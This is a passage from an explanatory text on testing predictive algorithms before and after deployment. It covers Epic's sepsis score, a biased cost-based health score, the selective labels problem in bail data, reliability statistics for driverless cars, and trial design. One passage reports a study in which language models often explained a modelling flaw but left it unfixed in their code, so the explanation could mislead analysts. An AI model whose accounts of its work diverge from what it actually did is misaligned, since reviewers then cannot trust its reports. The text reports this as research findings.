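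In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems built a sepsis score into its patient-record software, which more than half of US hospitals use. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the score before anyone outside the company had tested it adequately.

In 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the results were:

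| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The score caught 33% of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18% of all stays, but only 12% of those alerts were right. Most of the 843 patients whose sepsis it caught got antibiotics in good time anyway. The score might have helped the other 183, or about one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

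According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict when doctors will notice sepsis, so it can score well without giving them new information. A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), found that the score was no better than chance when it used only data from before treatment or tests.

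Those results describe the first version. In 2022 Epic released a second, which hospitals can train on their own records, and three studies have tested it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems where it was already triggering alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a silent run at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed a silent run at three hospitals around Boston, where the model had not been trained on local records.

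| Test | Version | Stays or visits | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, live | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, silent | 2 | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, silent | 2 | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different cutoffs and definitions of sepsis. But the improvement is real, because Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on the same patients and it reached only 0.65 to 0.84. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis that found a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, but Epic replied, fairly, that most of the studies tested its first-generation models. More than 100 organisations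 were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025, so the old results still matter to their patients.

Most alerts from the new version are still false, which may be acceptable. If a missed case is as bad as 50 false alarms, as in the triage example, a hospital should be willing to check nine patients to find one with sepsis. But it needs to know the true number of false alarms, and the 2026 studies show how much the reported number depends on how researchers count.

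Tuttle and colleagues measured performance in two ways. The common method uses only each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore ignores earlier false alarms for patients who later developed sepsis. This method gave the AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. The second method checked, for each hourly prediction, whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. These hourly results would be more informative for a nurse who has to answer the alarms. Hospitals often mute an alarm for some hours after it sounds. With eight hours of muting, the AUC was 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later true one.

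The mix of patients also affects the AUC. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Very few of those patients had sepsis, which makes the ranking easier. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all visits. The AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis. The same scores had AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions, and the share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%.

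Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The score flagged 60% of the rest, or about 42% of all cases.

A model that does well elsewhere still needs local testing. To catch 60% of the cases that Wong and colleagues counted, Michigan needed a cutoff of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. With Emory's cutoff, Michigan would have missed more patients. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the Epic model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

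Wong and colleagues' own figures may be a little too high because the alerts were live. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. Sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels, so the effect was probably small. An operator that wants a silent test without this effect should run it before staff come to rely on the algorithm.

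### Predicting the wrong thing

Doctors disagree about how to define sepsis, but every definition describes an illness. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a score that predicted cost instead. US health systems used it to choose patients for programmes offering extra help to people with complex needs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. But health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

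All three tests would have missed this because each would have compared predicted costs with actual costs. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) notes that the score even appeared well calibrated by race, meaning its cost predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for white ones.

Mansouri and Arai (2026) state in *Deployment-complete benchmarking* that test evidence supports an action only if all cases with the same evidence call for the same action. Suppose two patients each have a predicted cost of $9,000, but one is seriously ill and the other has planned a knee replacement. The health system should treat them differently, but to tell them apart it has to measure something else, because predicting costs more accurately won't help. In the hardest of Mansouri and Arai's simulations, a model with no error on the measured outcome still determined the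 right action in only 45% of cases.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* sketches questions that could expose such a mismatch before anyone trains a model. Adapted to the triage score, they are:

1. If an oracle could answer any question about this patient's future, what would the hospital ask? Probably whether the patient would deteriorate if left in the ordinary queue.
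2. Which recorded outcome stands in for the oracle's answer, and for whom do the two differ? A patient who needed intensive care but found no free bed may look well in the records.
3. Did earlier decisions change the outcome, or determine who has one on record?
4. Is there a plausible reason why each input should bear on the outcome?
5. How do the people in the records differ from those the hospital will use the score on?

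The third question catches the asthma error, and it has a mathematical form. Let X be what the hospital knows about a patient, T whether the patient got special care (1 for yes, 0 for no), Y the recorded outcome and Y(0) the outcome without special care. The hospital wants the expected value of Y(0) for a patient with characteristics X. A model trained on all the records estimates the expected value of Y instead, which mixes in the benefits of past care. Under two conditions, the hospital can get what it wants by training only on patients who went without:

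E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The first condition is that X includes everything that influenced both which patients got special care and how they would have done without it. The second is that some patients of every type did not get special care. Pneumonia patients with asthma barely meet the second condition, because nearly all of them got it.

Zhang and Coston tested whether language models account for this problem when asked to build a predictive model. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks in child welfare, healthcare and job training, and checked whether the resulting code estimated what would happen without intervention. Given only the data and a general description, six models tested in August 2026 did this in 0% of child-welfare and healthcare responses and 20% of job-training responses. Five newer models did it in 23% of responses for child welfare, 2% for healthcare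 and 78% for job training. The job-training data are well known among statisticians, which may explain the higher figures for that task.

A few plain sentences on how the intervention affects outcomes, and when people will use the predictions, raised the newer models to at least 99% in every setting. They can evidently fix the problem once someone points it out. Without those sentences, 57% of their child-welfare responses mentioned the problem but didn't fix it in the code. An analyst who reads only the explanation could easily think it had been fixed. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study in which expert analysts followed an AI agent's arbitrary preferences in 86% of such choices, so analysts may not catch the mistake.

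The study covers only the third question. In the healthcare task, a correct answer meant predicting the cost a patient would incur without extra care, which Zhang and Coston acknowledge is an imperfect stand-in for need. A language model could answer every case correctly and still repeat the error that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

### Defendants whose outcome nobody sees

Sometimes an earlier decision prevents the outcome from being observed, as when a court jails a defendant. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because those decisions determine which cases have a known result.

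Suppose a court tests a risk score on old bail records. The score rates 700 defendants as low risk. Judges released 600 of them before trial, and 60 of those failed to appear in court. The judges jailed the other 100, perhaps because of something they saw in the courtroom that isn't in the data. The error rate among the released defendants is 10%, but the rate for the whole low-risk group also depends on how many of the jailed defendants would have failed to appear if released.

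| Jailed low-risk defendants who would have failed to appear | Error rate in the records | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 10% | 65 of 700, or 9.3% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 70 of 700, or 10% |
| 50 of 100 | 10% | 110 of 700, or 15.7% |

Without further assumptions, the court knows only that the true rate is between 8.6%, if all the jailed defendants would have appeared, and 22.9%, if none would have. More records of the same kind won't narrow that range. Lenders have the same problem, because they see defaults only among people whose loans they approved. *A Validity Perspective* cites research in which the differences between groups in a model's predictions were notably smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants.

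Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around this using about 758,000 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013. Some judges release more people than others, and the courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of another 100, the algorithm can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The researchers can then compare how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear with how many of the strict judge's 80 did. No outcome is missing, because the algorithm only jails people whom a judge had released.

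The comparison assumes that the two judges see similar defendants. It also assumes that lenient judges aren't better at choosing whom to jail, since the algorithm would then get credit for their skill. It can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom even the lenient judges jailed.

The algorithm did better than the strict judges in this comparison. The records of released defendants also contained plain evidence of judges' mistakes. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

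The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision. It could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures to appear. These figures depend on a stronger assumption, that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded characteristics. The researchers repeated the simulation assuming that jailed defendants were riskier than they looked, and still found gains. But all these gains are simulated. No judge used the algorithm, and judges may care about things other than whether a defendant returns to court.

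### What the operator may claim

A good test on past records supports some or all of the claims below, but it doesn't show that people will be better off, because that depends on what staff do with the predictions.

| Claim | What the operator has to show |
|---|---|
| The algorithm predicts well for people like those in its records | Results on records it didn't learn from, for each important group and at several cutoffs |
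| It works outside the place where its developers built it | Results from another site, using an outcome that doesn't depend on the developer's own definition |
| It works here with current data | A silent run on the operator's own data feed, counting only predictions made before staff acted |
| Staff could cope with the alerts | The number of false alerts for each true one, counted as staff would receive them |
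| It predicts what the operator cares about | The oracle's question, the recorded stand-in, and the people for whom they differ |
| The error rate covers everyone | The number of people with no recorded outcome, and the range of error rates that this leaves open |

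## How much live experience would be enough

After testing an algorithm on past records and running it without acting on its output, an operator can learn more only by letting it affect people. The number of people needed depends on how often the algorithm goes wrong. A hospital would notice within months if its triage score missed a fifth of the patients who deteriorate. A harm that affects one patient in a million is much harder to judge, because a year's record will probably contain no cases, and might well contain none even if the true rate were ten times higher.

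### What 300 decisions without a failure show

Suppose every decision carries the same small chance p of a serious failure, and failures are independent of one another. Then n decisions in a row go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an algorithm makes n decisions without an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996) rounded up. After 300 decisions without an error, the limit is 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such runs would be free of errors. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 300 decisions aren't enough to show that.

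To show that a harm happens at most once in a million decisions, the operator needs three million decisions without that harm. An emergency department with 50,000 patients a year would take 60 years to collect them. If the harm occurs once, the operator needs about 4.7 million decisions in total, which would take about 95 years.

### Driving 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time of the study.

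Only a car much safer than a human driver is likely to pass that test. A car exactly as safe would cause about three deaths on average in 275 million miles and has a 5% chance of causing none. That chance is 9% for a car that is 20% safer, and only 74% even for one that is ten times safer.

To show a modest improvement, the operator therefore has to let deaths accumulate and compare the count with what human drivers would have caused. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about 54 deaths, and cars that are 20% safer would cause about 43. Chance alone often moves a count of 43 by six or seven in either direction, so the gap of 11 is barely large enough to detect. After one billion miles, the expected counts are 11 and 9, a difference too small to detect. The distance needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement, so demonstrating an improvement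 half as large takes about four times as many miles.

| What the cars have to show about deaths, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Better, if they are really 20% safer (50% chance of success) | 5 billion | 225 years |
| Better, if they are really 20% safer (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 518 years |
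| Better, if they are really 5% safer (80% chance of success) | 215 billion | Nearly 10,000 years |

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers of self-driving cars "cannot simply drive their way to safety". This is right about deaths, but other harms are more common, so a company can learn about them much sooner. It could show that its cars match the human rate of reported injuries after 3.9 million miles without an injury, and the rate of reported crashes after 1.6 million miles without a crash.

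### Even odds of another clean year

Some systems have to meet far stricter targets. A commonly quoted one for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The target is more reasonable than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that nobody could show, before use, that complex software is this reliable.

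Their main argument is about what a clean record says about the future. Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour, and suppose the system has run for t₀ hours without one. A system with failure rate λ does this with probability e^(−λt₀). Someone who starts with no opinion, and so gives every value of λ equal weight, should afterwards give each value the weight t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance that the system runs for another t hours without failing is then the average of e^(−λt) over those weights:

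∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some period without failing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After a year without failure, it has a 50% chance of surviving a second year, a 92% chance of surviving the next month, and a 10% chance of surviving the next nine years. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the operator would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

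This is consistent with the 3/n rule. The weights also give a 95% probability that λ is below 3/t₀, but a system with a rate just under that limit would fail about three times in the next t₀ hours.

People almost always start with some opinion of a system, so Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a person would have to believe before testing it. Suppose the system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. In one of their examples, a tester can give it that 50% chance only if they gave it a 46% chance before the test. The test added only four percentage points, so the tester needed nearly all of that confidence beforehand.

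### Copies, repairs and backups

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined ways to shorten the wait in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Running many copies at once helps, but not enough. If software fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion, the first failure takes about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy and 114 years with 10,000.

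Engineers can test some slow systems faster than real time. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so they can't test it much faster than that. But if a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. A benefits agency could run its formula on millions of invented claimants overnight if it had a separate way to work out the right answer for each. A hospital can't do this with a triage score, because it learns the right answer only from what happens to a real patient.

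Engineers can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system in which total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

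The last idea is to have several teams write the program separately and use the majority output. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if two actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely reveal no joint failure, and engineers who assume independence will believe the system is over 300 times more reliable than it is. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

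A hospital that counts on nurses to catch the score's mistakes is also assuming that the two make mistakes independently. In the invented example, 200 patients deteriorate, of whom the nurses miss 35% and the score misses 20%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 14 patients. But patients who are hard for a score to recognise are often hard for a nurse too, and the nurses caught only 15 of the 40 patients the score missed, so both missed 25.

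Very reliable software may exist, but people find out only after long use. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on such reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, for instance, engineers were to assume that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, which encouraged them to add separate safety mechanisms. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 demands without a failure can support a claim that the failure rate is no higher than that.

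### Starting from a stated confidence

If the confidence has to come from somewhere else, an assessor needs a disciplined way of adding it to the live record. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a weight for every possible failure rate. Few people have evidence for anything so detailed, so they tend to choose a mathematically convenient curve. When the record contains few failures or none, the details they made up can decide the result. The conservative method has three steps:

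1. State only the prior confidence that the evidence supports. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that a car causes at most 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, which would make it 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor doesn't say how the 90% is spread below that goal, or how bad the car might be in the other 10% of cases.
2. Among all the distributions that fit this statement, take the one least favourable to the claim. If the claim is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, and nobody has died, that distribution puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal and the remaining 10% just above the human rate. A far more dangerous car would probably have killed someone already, whereas one that is slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell from a safe one.
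3. Update that distribution on the live record.

Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the death rate the developers aim for, p the human rate and n the number of miles without a death. The lowest confidence that the assessor can justify is then:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula is easier to follow as odds. The assessor starts with odds of θ to 1 − θ that the car is safe enough, and driving n miles without a death multiplies those odds by about e^(n(p − ε)). A final confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues give the mileages for prior confidences of 10% and 90%, and the other two rows follow from their formula.

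| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Starting odds | Deathless miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | None |

The 3/n rule doesn't use prior confidence, yet the 275 million miles it requires is almost exactly what an assessor starting at even odds would need. An assessor with good reasons for confidence needs a quarter of that distance, and a sceptic needs considerably more. But no number of miles without a failure will convince either of them that the car is safer than the goal, because neither stated any prior confidence that it was.

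A single death greatly increases the mileage required. Suppose the claim is at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, or about two and a half times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence and no deaths, the formula requires about 186 million miles. Zhao and colleagues find that one death raises this to 3.88 billion. Under the least favourable distribution, a car that meets its goal is now almost perfect, because a death is least likely with such a car.

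How surprising a death would be depends on the lowest death rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines would sometimes fail even if the software never did. If the floor were one per 10¹² miles, the requirement after a death would be about 2.2 billion miles. The choice of floor makes no difference while there are no deaths, but after one it can change the requirement by more than a billion miles, so the assessor should choose the floor before anyone dies.

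### What a model argument is worth in miles

This method multiplies the odds by one factor for the model argument and another for the live record. Suppose a proof about the car's emergency braking, or a convincing analysis of its design, raises an assessor's prior confidence from 10% to 90%. The odds rise by a factor of 81, from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, which reduces the driving needed by 407 million miles. The assessor still needs 69 million miles to get from 90% to 95%. A good but incomplete argument can therefore be sufficient when combined with a feasible amount of experience.

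Operators often care less about a limit on the failure rate than about the next year. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give a formula for the lowest justifiable chance that a system will keep running without failure. For a system that an assessor thinks may be practically perfect, it produces these figures:

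| Prior confidence that the system practically never fails | Chance of a clean year, before any record | Chance of a second clean year, after one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% |

A year without a failure raises the sceptic's confidence substantially, to close to Littlewood and Strigini's even odds. For someone who starts out 90% confident, it cuts the remaining doubt by about three quarters.

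The least favourable distribution is different here. In the last row it gives the doubtful 10% a failure rate of about 0.7 a year, which is low enough for the system to survive the first year about half the time but high enough to create a serious risk of failure in the second. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who reuses one claim's worst case for another will be too optimistic, even while trying to be careful.

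The approach's weak point is the 90%. In the table of mileages, a developer who is allowed to declare 95% needs no driving at all. A track record could in principle justify the number. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, a method that has succeeded n times out of n will succeed again with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight would justify 90%. But a success here means a car known to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and by the 3/n rule, showing that for each of the eight cars would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

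The confidence therefore has to come mainly from arguments from the model. One suggestion is to give the car a simple safety system, separate from its machine learning, that only has to bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can check by conventional methods. Even so, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) say in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that how to justify prior confidence strong enough for the safety levels people now want is an unsolved problem. At the very least, somebody other than the operator should set the number and publish the reasons for it.

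### Independent cases

All these calculations treat each case as an independent trial. Suppose a hospital has 300 decisions without a failure, but they come from scoring 30 patients ten times each. If the ten scores for a patient tend to be right or wrong together, the hospital has closer to 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 1%. An error in a rule, like Robodebt's income averaging, is an extreme case. Even a million correct decisions about people with steady incomes would not have shown whether the rule worked for people whose incomes varied.

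Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to allow for doubt about whether the tests are independent. They find that, strangely, the lowest justifiable confidence first rises and then falls as tests without failure accumulate. A very long run without failure could mean that the system is reliable, but it could also mean that the tests were too easy or that the checking procedure misses failures. An assessor who gave those other explanations any weight at the start must give them more as the run continues.

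If the system is simple enough to be free of faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that a nuclear shutdown system has no faults, but sees a 10% chance that its test results are positively correlated. Under the least favourable distribution, no amount of failure-free testing will raise the assessor's confidence above about 87.5%. Someone has to investigate the possible correlation directly, for example by planting known failures and seeing whether the checks catch them. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a few isolated failures justify more confidence than none, because they are evidence against the explanation that successes come in long runs.

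### Unchanged conditions

A record also depends on the conditions in which the operator collected it. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, enough for 95% confidence there, and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no new miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software.

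The second city needs 170 million, compared with 69 million for the first, because the assessor starts from a weaker claim. In the first city, the assessor was 90% confident that the car met its goal. For the second, the assessor has stated only 80% confidence that the car does no worse there than in the first, and the conservative method assumes nothing beyond that. An operator that wants credit for its old record needs a specific argument that the new place resembles the old one, and that argument is again model reasoning.

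The benchmark can also change. Kalra and Paddock note that the US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicles. Under the 3/n rule, this raises the requirement from 173 million miles without a death at the 1994 rate to 275 million at the 2013 rate.

### Complete reporting

The 3/n rule gives an upper limit only on the rate of failures that somebody notices. If the operator learns of only a fraction d of failures, the limit on the true rate is 3/(d × n). A benefits agency that hears about one in ten of its wrong decisions, and gets no complaints about 300 decisions, can conclude only that its error rate is probably below 10%. A court can't observe what the defendants it jailed would have done if released, so for them d is zero and the rule gives no limit.

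Comparisons with human drivers can mislead because many of their crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers, but an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included. If a driverless fleet reports every crash, however minor, comparing it with the reported rate will make human drivers look about twice as safe as they are.

A record of every failure can still leave out too much about each one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines a monitor that watches a driverless car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing something dangerous. Some logs record which of these happened, and others record only that the monitor failed. Even a detailed log takes some interpretation.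 When a car brakes and arrives safely, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether it needed to brake.

Until a failure occurs, the assessor needs the same number of clean decisions whether or not the log records the type of failure. After a single failure, the numbers differ. In one scenario, the monitor fails after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure then needs roughly 10 billion more clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who does know needs about 10 trillion.

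So the assessor with less information reaches the more optimistic conclusion, even though both use a method designed to be conservative. Suppose the failure was a needless intervention. Under the informed assessor's least favourable distribution, a good monitor makes almost no errors of that type, so the failure is strong evidence that this monitor isn't good. The calculation based on the vaguer log omits that possibility. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never intervenes needlessly, one such failure reduces the justifiable confidence to zero, and no number of clean decisions will restore it.

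These are worst cases with illustrative numbers, and a regulator doesn't have to adopt the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the evidence. But recording the type of each failure takes little effort compared with observing trillions of extra decisions. If the operator has lost that detail, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that could have produced the total, and using the lowest resulting confidence.

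## Releasing on a small scale with a comparison group

Even a long and complete live record can mislead, because an algorithm that changes how people are treated also changes the outcomes used to judge it. In the invented emergency department, the triage score's detection rate fell from 80% to 71% because early treatment worked. An algorithm can also harm people in a way that makes its predictions look better.

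### Harm that improves accuracy

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of needless radiotherapy. Until now it has treated everyone. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who are predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

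Invented numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy. Of 200 patients, half have slow-growing tumours, and radiotherapy makes no difference to their survival.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors whom the model had rated the better risk | 60 of 100 | 60 of 80 |
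| Deaths among those it had rated the worse risk | 60 of 100 | 80 of 120 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of the two shares just above it in the table. The AUC rises by 0.11 even though twenty more patients die. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found AUC increases of more than 0.1 without assuming extreme treatment effects.

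However, a rising AUC isn't always a bad sign. In their simplest setting, where the operator used to treat everybody or nobody and now treats one of two groups, whether it is a bad sign depends on both the old policy and the new one.

| Old policy | New policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everybody | Treat only those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
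| Treat nobody | Treat those with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everybody | Treat only those with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The triage score belongs in the top row, where a fall in accuracy is a good sign. A hospital that withdrew it because its accuracy had fallen would lose a tool that worked.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, is more informative. The cancer model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after release, the new policy either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model must therefore become miscalibrated for some patients. The cancer centre could notice the drop from 40% to 20%, but it couldn't be sure that the model caused it, because sicker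 patients or a new drug shortage might have the same effect. To rule those out, the centre needs a comparison group of patients from the same months whose doctors didn't use the model.

### Designing the trial

An operator can get that comparison group by randomising individual people, decision-makers or whole sites. Randomising patients is the simplest, but it can bias the comparison when they share a waiting room. When the score moves one patient up the queue, others move back, including patients in the comparison group, and their worse outcomes make the score look better than it is. Nurses who see the score for half their patients may also start to prioritise the rest in the same way, which makes the score look less useful than it is.

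The hospital can avoid the queue problem by randomising shifts, and it can avoid both problems by joining a trial that randomises hospitals. But patients who share a shift or a hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information. With m patients in each shift or hospital and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients as one that randomises patients individually. If ρ is 0.001, randomising shifts of 46 patients increases the number needed by about 5%, while randomising hospitals with 5,000 patients each multiplies it by six.

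The size also depends on how large a benefit the hospital wants to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of deterioration without and with the score, the usual formula for the number of patients in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 2% to 1.4%, as in the invented trial, the hospital needs about 7,300 patients in each group, which takes three and a half months if it sees 50,000 patients a year. Detecting a fall half as large requires nearly 32,000 in each group, or 15 months of patients.

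A trial needs fewer patients if it randomises only the people an algorithm flags. In the Swedish trial *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, researchers scored the mammograms of women whose screening had found nothing, invited those in the top 6.9% to take part, and gave an additional MRI scan to a randomly chosen half. The triage hospital could send a random half of its flagged patients to a doctor at once. If this reduced the share who deteriorated from 16% to 10%, about 490 patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But staff would have to leave the other half in the ordinary queue despite having reason to think they were in danger, and the hospital would learn nothing about the patients the score moves down the queue.

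The outcome should matter to the people concerned, and investigators should be able to measure it in the same way in both groups. A trial of a sepsis alert could fail the second requirement, because alerts can affect who counts as having sepsis. Outcomes that matter also tend to take a long time to measure. The main outcome in the MRI trial, advanced breast cancer, takes 27 months to measure, so the researchers planned to report first how many cancers the scans found. An early result is useful, but investigators should not rely on it alone, because the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats also doubled the death rate.

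A short trial can also miss changes in how people work. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of felony sentencing in Virginia in which judges used risk scores less over time. Doctors, on the other hand, may come to rely on an algorithm too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy. After doctors had used AI routinely, they found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. This is one study with no randomised comparison, but a trial of a few months would be unlikely to detect such an effect.

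### Breast screening in Sweden

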